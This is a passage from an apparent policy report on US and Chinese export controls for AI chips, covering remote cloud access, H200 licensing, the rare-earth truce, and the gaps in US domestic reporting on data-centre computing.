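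This exception therefore depends on checking how the chips are used, which is the weakest part of export enforcement. At first, BIS may rely only on the exporter's report. An international agreement would face the same problem, so any method BIS developed to verify these reports might later be useful between states.

### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are used for. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

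This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and certain reporting conditions are met. For example, if an American company and a Malaysian company build identical data centres in Johor, each with 5,000 H100s and only Malaysian customers, only the Malaysian company's supplier needs a licence, though the American company's supplier must send BIS detailed product information every month. Section 744.24 applies if either data centre later rents 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company.

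Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns the monthly report to the American recipient. WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster assign it to whoever exports or transfers the chips, which fits the exemption, since that party would otherwise need the licence. An American cloud company that moves its own chips between sites in Malaysia could be both the recipient and the party transferring them.

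The exemption treats a company's nationality as a sign of trustworthiness, partly for a practical reason: US authorities can investigate a company based in Seattle more easily than one based in Kuala Lumpur. But American ownership does not prevent a customer from lying about who it works for, and the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in all five markets. The monthly reports do at least cover American-owned chips in these countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the president has also talked about possibly restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

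BIS's summary and the other law firms name five countries, but Holland & Knight list a sixth, the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. BIS does not single out the UAE for diversion risk. Whether the UAE is listed may make little difference to most buyers there, because the controls that preceded the Diffusion Rule already required licences for most of the Middle East. The exception would matter more, because it could give companies such as G42 a standing permission similar to the one that validated end users have lost.

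### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS used to advise cloud companies that the "service of providing computational capacity" fell outside the EAR, because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale describe the new rule as a significant exception to that advice and question whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises all of it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 law to access through cloud computing. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). The bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

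BIS's support for the bill does not prove that it lacked the power, since an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it already has. BIS's case that it had the power is strongest for new shipments, because export law has long allowed it to refuse goods for a particular use. BIS can also reasonably call a chip's first work for a Chinese customer a change of use. Its case is weakest for the arrangements covered by the 90-day deadline, where the chips and the customer may both be the same as before.

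Companies may have trouble testing this in court because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for challenging an agency's rules. They could still argue that BIS had acted outside its powers. BIS announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale read as a sign that agencies were divided over whether to issue it.

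The bill could affect American data centres more than the rule does. A law that controlled access to chips, as well as their shipment or transfer, could apply to a Chinese company that rented chips in Texas. The US government would still control the checks, but a chip would no longer be exempt because it was in the United States.

### Pressure on host states

The rule puts duties on companies, but BIS also threatens governments. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A country whose officials fail to stop private companies from breaking the rule could lose access to chips, or pay more to sell unrelated goods in the United States.

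This gives host states a reason to collect their own information, and Malaysia had begun to do so before BIS issued the rule. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. In November 2026, about a week before the rule, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

A site's declared chip count can be checked against its power use. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so a site with 3,000 of them should draw about 4 megawatts when busy. If it draws 8 megawatts, the owner may have undeclared chips or other equipment that accounts for the difference. Low power use is harder to interpret, because the chips could be idle or could have been moved out of the country.

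Malaysia might pass this information to Washington to avoid penalties, but it would hold the records under its own law and could decide whom to share them with. As the minister described it, the duty would apply to data centres in Malaysia generally, so an American company in Johor would have to report its chips to a foreign government, even though its nationality exempts it from the new American licence.

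## Chip sales to China and China's response

BIS wrote the remote-access rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot buy at home. But since 2025 the Trump administration has twice let Nvidia sell some powerful chips in China under conditions it set, and both times the Chinese government held its companies back from buying them. China has also written export rules that closely resemble the American ones, and each government has suspended some of its rules in return for the other doing the same.

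### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 2,400, less than a sixth of an H100's, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD, another American chip designer, agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of the revenue from their licensed chip sales in China. This payment does not help the government verify who is using the chips.

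On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has about the same total processing performance as the H100 and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into a rule on 15 January 2026. In its announcement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

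### What an H200 licence requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, and it often limits how fast the chip can run a trained model. The H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of about 16,000 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

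Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify. Exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial, so the company has a better chance of getting H200s in China than in Malaysia.

The rule also caps the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau at half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product went on sale. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s at home, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The exporter must show that its Chinese orders will not delay American ones or use factory capacity that American customers need.

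To apply the cap, BIS requires the exporter to report how many of the chips it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States. This export rule therefore also gives the government data on domestic computing, but only a national total for one product. The exporter does not have to tell BIS where those chips are or who is using them.

Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample it chooses from every shipment and certify that the chips' speed, memory and connections are no better than the exporter declared. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States for this testing on their way to China. This lets the government collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff, which Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* describes as part of the arrangement.

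BIS's announcement describes the testing as a check on "performance and security", but the duties listed in the rule mostly concern performance. The laboratory does not have to look for hidden functions that might worry a Chinese buyer, and laboratories under Chinese control may not do the testing.

The strictest conditions apply to remote use of the chips. The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran. The company that receives the chips must deny access to military users and parties on the Entity List. If it rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may share the weights of models trained on them with users not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop a customer from publishing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s. Several Chinese developers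 publish open-weight models, and it is unclear whether BIS meant to prevent this.

Most of these conditions depend on promises that the exporter collects from the buyer. BIS intends to confirm the relevant claims "using any methods it deems appropriate", which could include a visit under the 2004 understanding. The rule does not require location checks, regular inventories after delivery or a record of how much computing each customer uses, though BIS can add conditions to individual licences.

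### Approvals, shipments and the Hong Kong stockpile

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The figures come from a House Foreign Affairs Committee report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Defense Department has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military. BIS uses a different legal test to identify a "military end user", so the approvals did not necessarily break the January rule.

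Far fewer chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two people familiar with the matter who said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing had allowed only small quantities into the mainland. Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If all ten companies that Washington reportedly approved had received that many, the total would be about 100,000, or roughly a ninth of the number in the House report.

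Nvidia has confirmed that it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that this figure covers the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200. The figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had sold 600,000 H200s that quarter, their average price would have been at most $4,000, far below the real price. Most of the chips in Hong Kong must therefore have been sold in earlier quarters or not yet counted as sales, unless the sources overestimated the stockpile.

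On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia between Jensen Huang's resignation and his reinstatement that month, said that the company was "no longer shipping" the licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The licensing policy stayed in place. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Congress was moving towards tighter limits, and in early December the AI Overwatch Act, which concerns these sales, was among the bills cleared for the defence package.

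Weaker chips make up a separate and possibly larger trade. CNA cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at list price. Reuters describes the cards as compliant with export rules, so the conditions on the H200 presumably do not apply to them.

Huang argues that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, while sales would keep it dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replies that China will develop its own chips "one way or another" and that American chips help it in the meantime. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both positions. Both men have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with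 Chinese developers.

China's restrictions on the H200 count against Huang's argument, because a government that limits imports to avoid dependence is unlikely to become dependent by accident. A ban could still do harm, however. According to one of CNA's sources, Chinese companies were paying about three times the previous year's price for H200 servers by late October, which suggests that domestic chips had not replaced them.

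### The summons of Nvidia

China's objections to tracking became public soon after the H20 returned to sale. On 31 July 2025, eight days after the AI Action Plan proposed exploring location verification, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia. It told the company to explain the risk of "backdoors" (hidden ways to access or control a device) in the H20 and to provide supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

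Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer added that they had no kill switches or spyware, and argued that chips should never have them.

Part of the regulator's case was already public, since the original Chip Security Act and the AI Action Plan had both raised location checks. But the regulator published no evidence that the H20s it asked about could secretly report their location or that anyone in the United States could switch them off. Nvidia's denial did not prove otherwise, since a manufacturer cannot easily show that a complex chip has no hidden function.

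Nvidia later released monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, but this did not confirm the allegation of a backdoor. Customers chose to install the first version, whereas a backdoor would work without their knowledge. The software did show that a chip sold without a location service can gain one later. A Chinese engineer who examined an H20 in July 2025 and found nothing suspicious would therefore still have had to examine every later update.

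After the summons, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in August 2025, especially for government work. In September they told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. This guidance appears to have had an effect, since Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

Security may not have been the main reason. In 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should prioritize Chinese chips for running the models. Officials who were convinced that Nvidia's chips contained backdoors would probably not have let leading developers train models on them, unless they thought there was no adequate substitute. The policy fits better with an effort to create demand for Chinese chips while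 companies still need some American ones. If that is the main aim, a US promise not to track chips would not persuade China to open its market.

### China's own checks on foreign buyers

China objected to American monitoring while building a similar system for its own exports. Its Export Control Law of 2020 and regulations that took effect in December 2024 allow the Ministry of Commerce to control dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters must submit documents on who will use the goods and for what purpose. The foreign user must promise not to change the use or pass the goods on without the ministry's permission.

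The ministry can check whether users keep these promises. If a foreign buyer does not cooperate and the ministry cannot confirm the user or the use, it can put the buyer on a watch list. Chinese companies can then no longer use simplified licences to supply that buyer. The watch list closely resembles BIS's Unverified List. A stricter control list can bar a foreign buyer from receiving controlled goods, much as the Entity List does.

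China's export rules already place duties on companies in the United States. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements and related magnets. Rare earths are metals used in products such as electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China dominates their processing. An American factory that wants the magnets must tell the Chinese government, through its supplier, how it will use them. Foreign companies complained that year that Chinese officials were asking for confidential details of their production and customers.

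The American claim that only one side checks the other's companies would therefore be wrong for trade in general, but it holds for AI computing, because the Chinese licences cover magnets and metals, and an American data centre can train a model without reporting it to the ministry. It is also much less clear how often Chinese officials visit foreign users than how often BIS officials do.

### The rare-earth measures and the affiliates rule

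Both governments tried to extend their controls in the autumn of 2025. BIS acted first, with the affiliates rule of 30 September. Until then, a foreign subsidiary did not fall under the Entity List merely because its parent was on it. The new rule covered any foreign company in which listed parties together owned at least 50 per cent. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of a company owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another, which the rule would cover. The rule exempted companies in the United States, even those more than half owned by a listed party.

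China responded on 9 October with much wider controls on rare earths. Under one measure, a foreign company would need Chinese permission to export certain products made outside China if controlled Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of their value. China also claimed control over certain foreign products made with its rare-earth technology, even if they contained no Chinese materials. It would review export applications individually if they involved advanced chips or AI with potential military uses.

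The two systems have much in common.

| Who or what the control covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers that officials cannot verify | Unverified List | Watch list |
| Named buyers that pose a risk | Entity List | Control list |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | 50 per cent ownership (suspended) | 50 per cent ownership, for rare earths (suspended) |
| Foreign products with domestic content | Usually above 25 per cent of value, or 10 per cent for some destinations; no minimum for some goods | At least 0.1 per cent, for certain rare-earth products (suspended) |
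| Foreign products made with domestic technology | Foreign direct product rule | Certain rare-earth products (suspended) |

China's 0.1 per cent threshold is far lower than the usual American one, but it applied to a narrow set of products, and BIS has no minimum for some advanced computing goods. The two systems differ mainly in enforcement. BIS has officers abroad and decades of experience with inspections, while China suspended its rules on foreign-made products before they were due to take effect in December 2025.

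That suspension was part of a truce between Trump and Xi Jinping. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the exchange, in which China paused the October measures for a year and the United States did the same with the affiliates rule. In November 2026 both governments extended the pauses to 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) left the rule's text ready to be reinstated, and Crowell & Moring stress that the suspension does not repeal the rule. The pause did not cover China's April licensing system for rare earths.

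### After the November rule

A week after these extensions, the United States strained the truce by announcing the remote-access rule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. US officials had already complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, so each side could now accuse the other of not keeping to the understanding.

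China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. It accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to the state-media report *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". The term "long-arm jurisdiction" would also fairly describe China requiring a licence for Japanese magnets.

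China was more restrained in practice. About a week after the American announcement, it extended a separate suspension, due to end on 27 November, of its curbs on critical mineral exports to the United States. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) gives the new end date as 27 January 2027. One analyst quoted by CNA expected Beijing to keep a low profile unless it had to respond. Another thought the Match Act, the bill on chipmaking equipment in the defence package, was "likely to be a pretty big red line".

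### Bargaining and coercion

The exchange of suspensions can be read as a hopeful sign. Each government has a control that hurts the other, so each has something to offer, and neither has to rely on goodwill. This gives China a stronger position than it had in 2004, when it let American inspectors in mainly to obtain American goods. In principle, the two governments could trade inspection access, with BIS officers confirming that Alibaba was using its H200s as declared and Chinese officials confirming that an American factory was not putting Chinese magnets in missiles. Both governments' rules already provide for checks on foreign users.

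So far, however, the United States and China have traded the removal of controls rather than access for verification. Suspending rules on both sides leaves fewer checks in place than before. The bargain is also easy to monitor, because each government publishes its rules and customs data show roughly how many magnets cross the border. An agreement to limit AI training would require each side to obtain information about the other's data centres that is not public.

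A less hopeful reading is that the two governments are coercing each other, and that each new check makes inspection look more like espionage. The information they collect gives some support to this view. The H200 rule requires details of a Chinese data centre's physical security and the names of its remote users, which would also interest an intelligence agency. Beijing could likewise use details of which American factories depend on Chinese magnets to choose targets for a future embargo. Guo Shan, an economist quoted by CNA, thought the scandal over chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety.

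The evidence for bargaining is stronger on trade rules, since the suspensions stayed in place even after the November rule. The case for expecting mutual inspections is much weaker. Both governments have an interest in learning about the other's industry, but neither has offered more access to its own in these negotiations. Each also uses the information it now collects to restrict the other side, which gives companies a reason to disclose as little as they can.

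### Chips made in China

American leverage over data centres in China depends largely on Chinese demand for American chips. If a Chinese company buys a Huawei Ascend chip instead of an H200, no American exporter collects a customer list, no American laboratory tests the chip and no Nvidia software reports its location. The chip may still be subject to US law. BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips were probably made with American technology in breach of its rules, and that using them anywhere could be a violation. But BIS has no practical way to track such a chip from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre.

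Public estimates of China's AI chip output vary widely and are mostly forecasts. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend range. A die is a single piece of processed silicon, and a 910C contains two. The 1.6 million figure may include dies from existing stocks, such as those Huawei allegedly obtained from TSMC through front companies.

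A 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500, so the planned output can be compared with the American approvals:

600,000 × 12,500 = 7.5 billion TPP

879,868 × 16,000 ≈ 14.1 billion TPP

The second line treats every approved chip as an H200, which slightly understates the total because AMD's chip has a higher TPP. On paper, the approved chips had almost twice the computing power of Huawei's planned 2026 production of its best chip. China's willingness to give up that much computing power shows how much it values its own supply. The comparison leaves out other Chinese manufacturers, as well as software and memory, which affect how much useful work a chip can do.

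Before the remote-access rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Business Times. That leaves about 60 per cent for legal imports and chips made in China. If the rule works and Beijing keeps limiting imports, the domestic share should grow. Investors seemed to expect this, since shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 per cent the day after the announcement. To include domestic chips in a national count, foreign inspectors would need China's production records and access to the sites where the chips run.

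## What the United States checks at home

Foreign inspectors counting chips in the United States would also need records and access to data centres, but the US government has no general register of the country's AI chips. It came closest to creating one in 2024, when BIS questioned leading AI companies and proposed regular reports on their largest clusters. Most checks since then cover AI models and the companies that build them, and have little to do with the computing hardware they use.

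### The reporting duties of 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information on AI models and hardware. Companies developing the most capable models had to report their training plans, who held the finished weights, how they protected those weights and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A country joining an agreement on AI training would have to declare much the same facts.

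BIS turned the order into a proposed rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. A company would have to notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or if it planned to do either within six months. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, so the cluster threshold works out at:

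10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s

At 40 per cent of its peak, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold in about a month:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

A company with 20,000 H100s could reach the threshold for reporting a model in about five months, and would have had to report the model but not the cluster. The cluster threshold was also ambiguous, because the proposal did not specify the length of the numbers used in the operations it counted. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so if BIS had counted 8-bit operations, about 50,000 H100s would have been enough to reach the cluster threshold. The export rules avoid this problem by using total processing performance (TPP).

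After a notification, BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. All the required topics concerned models. The order also required information on each cluster's location and computing power. BIS could have asked for this because the list of topics was open-ended, but the proposed text did not require it to.

The reporting duty applied to firms organised under US law, "including foreign branches", wherever their chips were. An American company would have reported a branch's cluster in Malaysia as well as its own cluster in Texas. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

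BIS relied for its authority on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand records from companies and inspect their "premises or property". BIS planned to use only the power to demand records routinely. The act also forbids officials to disclose what they collect this way unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence, so no foreign government would ordinarily have seen the reports.

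Part of this scheme did operate. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. AI computing in the United States has therefore faced compulsory scrutiny, but only through one round of questions that companies answered about themselves.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. BIS appears never to have finalized the proposed rule. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, so a later president could use it to start again if Congress keeps renewing the part that covers collecting information.

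### Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed that American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a provider would have to run an identification programme, make sure that its foreign resellers ran one too, and report certain transactions involving large AI models. Banks have long had to identify their customers in a similar way. BIS quoted Alan Estevez, its head at the time, as saying that the aim was to stop foreign hackers from using "our own cloud infrastructure" against the United States.

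This proposal had a firmer legal basis than the reporting rule. Its text, reproduced by Justia (2024), bases the identity checks on an order that Trump himself signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term. Biden's order added the reports on AI training. Revoking Biden's order therefore removed the basis for only part of the proposal, but the Commerce Department does not seem to have completed or withdrawn the rule.

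Under the rule, the government would have learned who was renting American computing from abroad and, in some cases, that they were training a large model. It would not have learned how many chips a provider had, and the reports would not have covered an American customer training the same model on the same chips.

Its absence leaves a gap that is hard to reconcile with the remote-access rule of November 2026. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes BIS's description of that rule as covering supplies to "overseas data centers". No final federal rule requires a provider in Texas to report that it has rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. Sanctions and the export rules that forbid Americans to support foreign military intelligence still apply, but they depend on the provider recognising a forbidden customer.

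### Testing models and auditing companies

Oversight since 2025 has mostly taken other forms. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examines models that developers choose to submit. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their new models before and after release. That November, it published results from a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, run jointly with its British counterpart.

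The joint test shows that an American company can let a foreign government examine an unreleased product. But the British testers were studying what the model could do, so they did not need to know how many chips had trained it or where those chips were. A developer that admits testers from a close ally also may not be willing to admit testers from China.

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An external auditor could in principle check a company's chip inventory against its purchase records, but press accounts of the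 accord don't mention this task or any role for foreign auditors.

State laws are binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden's order used. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026) also lists Illinois, Colorado and Texas among the states whose AI laws will probably set the standard companies must meet.

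California's threshold is an amount of computing, which the state has no independent way to measure. A developer adds up its own training operations and decides whether the law applies. If it used 2 × 10²⁶ operations but claimed to have used half the threshold, the state would have no register of chips to check the claim against. It would have to rely on whistleblowers, whom the law protects, or on the company's own documents.

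The table compares the information each measure provides.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Where the chips are | How many there are | What they compute | Foreign access to results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under the 2023 order | Revoked | Yes, for large clusters | Total computing power only | Large training runs | None |
| Cloud customer checks | Proposed in 2024, apparently not final | No | No | Some training by foreign customers | None |
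| CAISI testing | Voluntary | No | No | No, it tests the resulting model | Possible if the developer agrees |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No known duty | No known duty | No known duty | No known provision |
| California and New York laws | In force in California; from January 2027 in New York | No | No | Whether a model passes 10²⁶ operations, by the developer's own count | Published documents only |

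Model tests and chip counts measure different things, so neither can replace the other. A laboratory might pass every safety test while building twice the computing capacity it had promised, and a perfect count of its chips would not show whether its latest model could help someone make a biological weapon. An agreement limiting dangerous capabilities might depend mainly on tests like CAISI's, but one limiting the size of training runs would need information about computing that no measure now in force collects.

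### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered many AI bills but passed none that would fill this gap. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. One would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act together. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add disclosures and audits for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. To judge how much of its research a company had handed over to AI, auditors might need to see which jobs its chips were running.

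Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The framework behind it would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review these developers regularly and report imminent dangers within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Because the thresholds depend on a developer's models and finances, a company that rented out 100,000 of its own chips but trained no models would probably fall outside the bill.

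Bills that deal with data centres as buildings mostly concern electricity and water. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would direct federal regulators to protect other electricity customers from the costs of supplying data centres. Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would make data centres disclose their emissions, energy use and water use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A foreign government could use published figures on power use to estimate how much computing a site could hold, though Warner did not design his bill to verify AI development.

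The chip measures in the annual defence bill were closer to becoming law in early December, and they mainly concern foreign buyers. The AI Overwatch Act may be an exception. Lau and colleagues report that its updated text would ban remote access to the most advanced chips as well as their sale to China. If the final wording covered access to chips in the United States, a provider in Texas would have to check whether its customers were Chinese.

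Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised more oversight from January 2027. Leading House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. But the administration has opposed binding safety rules, Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate. The *Blue Wave* briefing ranks chip export controls among the measures most likely to pass. Passing them would widen the difference between checks at home and abroad.

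### 100,000 H100s in Texas and in Malaysia

Suppose an American company orders 100,000 H100s for a new data centre in Texas, and a Malaysian company orders the same number for one in Johor. Each owner rents out its chips and trains no models itself. Each cluster has a TPP of 1.6 billion and draws about 140 megawatts when busy.

| Subject | The Texas owner must tell | The Malaysian owner must tell |
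|---|---|---|
| Number and model of chips | No federal register | BIS, through the supplier's licence application; Malaysia's trade ministry, under a planned law (number only) |
| Moving chips to another site in the same country | Nobody under the export rules | BIS, if the move counts as a transfer that needs a licence |
| Sending chips abroad | BIS, where the destination requires a licence | BIS, where a licence is needed, and Malaysia's trade ministry |
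| Who the customers are | Nobody routinely | Its supplier, which must keep records for BIS; the trade ministry, under the planned law |
| Renting 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Nobody under section 744.24 | BIS, which must authorise it first |
| Electricity use | Its utility | Its utility; the trade ministry, under the planned law |
| What the customers compute | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely, apart from reports on exempt recommender systems |

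Because the Texas owner needs more than 75 megawatts, a 2025 Texas law requires it to tell its utility about, among other things, its backup generators and any similar requests for power elsewhere in the state. It must also declare the type, location and value of its equipment to the county for property tax. Officials could estimate the size of the cluster by combining these records. But the utility and the county collect them for their own purposes, and neither has to count the chips or report a count to Washington.

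If the owner in Johor were American, its supplier would not need the special licence for Malaysia but would have to report to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, each report includes the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. If the same American company had 100,000 chips in Johor and another 100,000 in Texas, BIS would therefore receive reports only on the chips in Johor.

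Malaysia's government expects to put its own data centre bill to parliament in 2027. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that owners will have to declare only chips that are subject to US export controls. The law would therefore give Malaysia a partial register of the computing on its soil, omitting any chips that US rules don't control.

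In November the trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, thought this understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. He added that colocation companies, which rent out space and power for other firms' machines, may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Even an honest company could therefore find it difficult to meet a licence condition requiring the owner to identify every user.

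Power figures can help check a declared number of chips, but they are a poor basis for estimating the number without a declaration. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites Tom's Hardware's objection that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from electricity use alone. A site drawing 140 megawatts could contain 100,000 H100s under heavy load or fewer chips that each use more power.

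The United States can also get information about the Johor cluster from the Malaysian government. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said US authorities who wanted confirmation "can always check with the government". He did not describe a similar way for Malaysia to ask about the cluster in Texas.

### Why chips at home get different treatment

One reason for the difference is jurisdiction. BIS has most influence over a foreign buyer before the chips leave, because it cannot easily search a building in Johor afterwards. In Texas, prosecutors can demand records and federal agents can get a warrant, so the government has less need to collect information in advance. This reasoning makes sense for investigating known suspects but is less convincing for finding unknown ones, because a judge will not issue a warrant to search every data centre in Texas for a Chinese customer. BIS justified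 the November rule as a way to stop companies evading existing restrictions, and a Chinese company can train the same model on chips in Texas or Johor.

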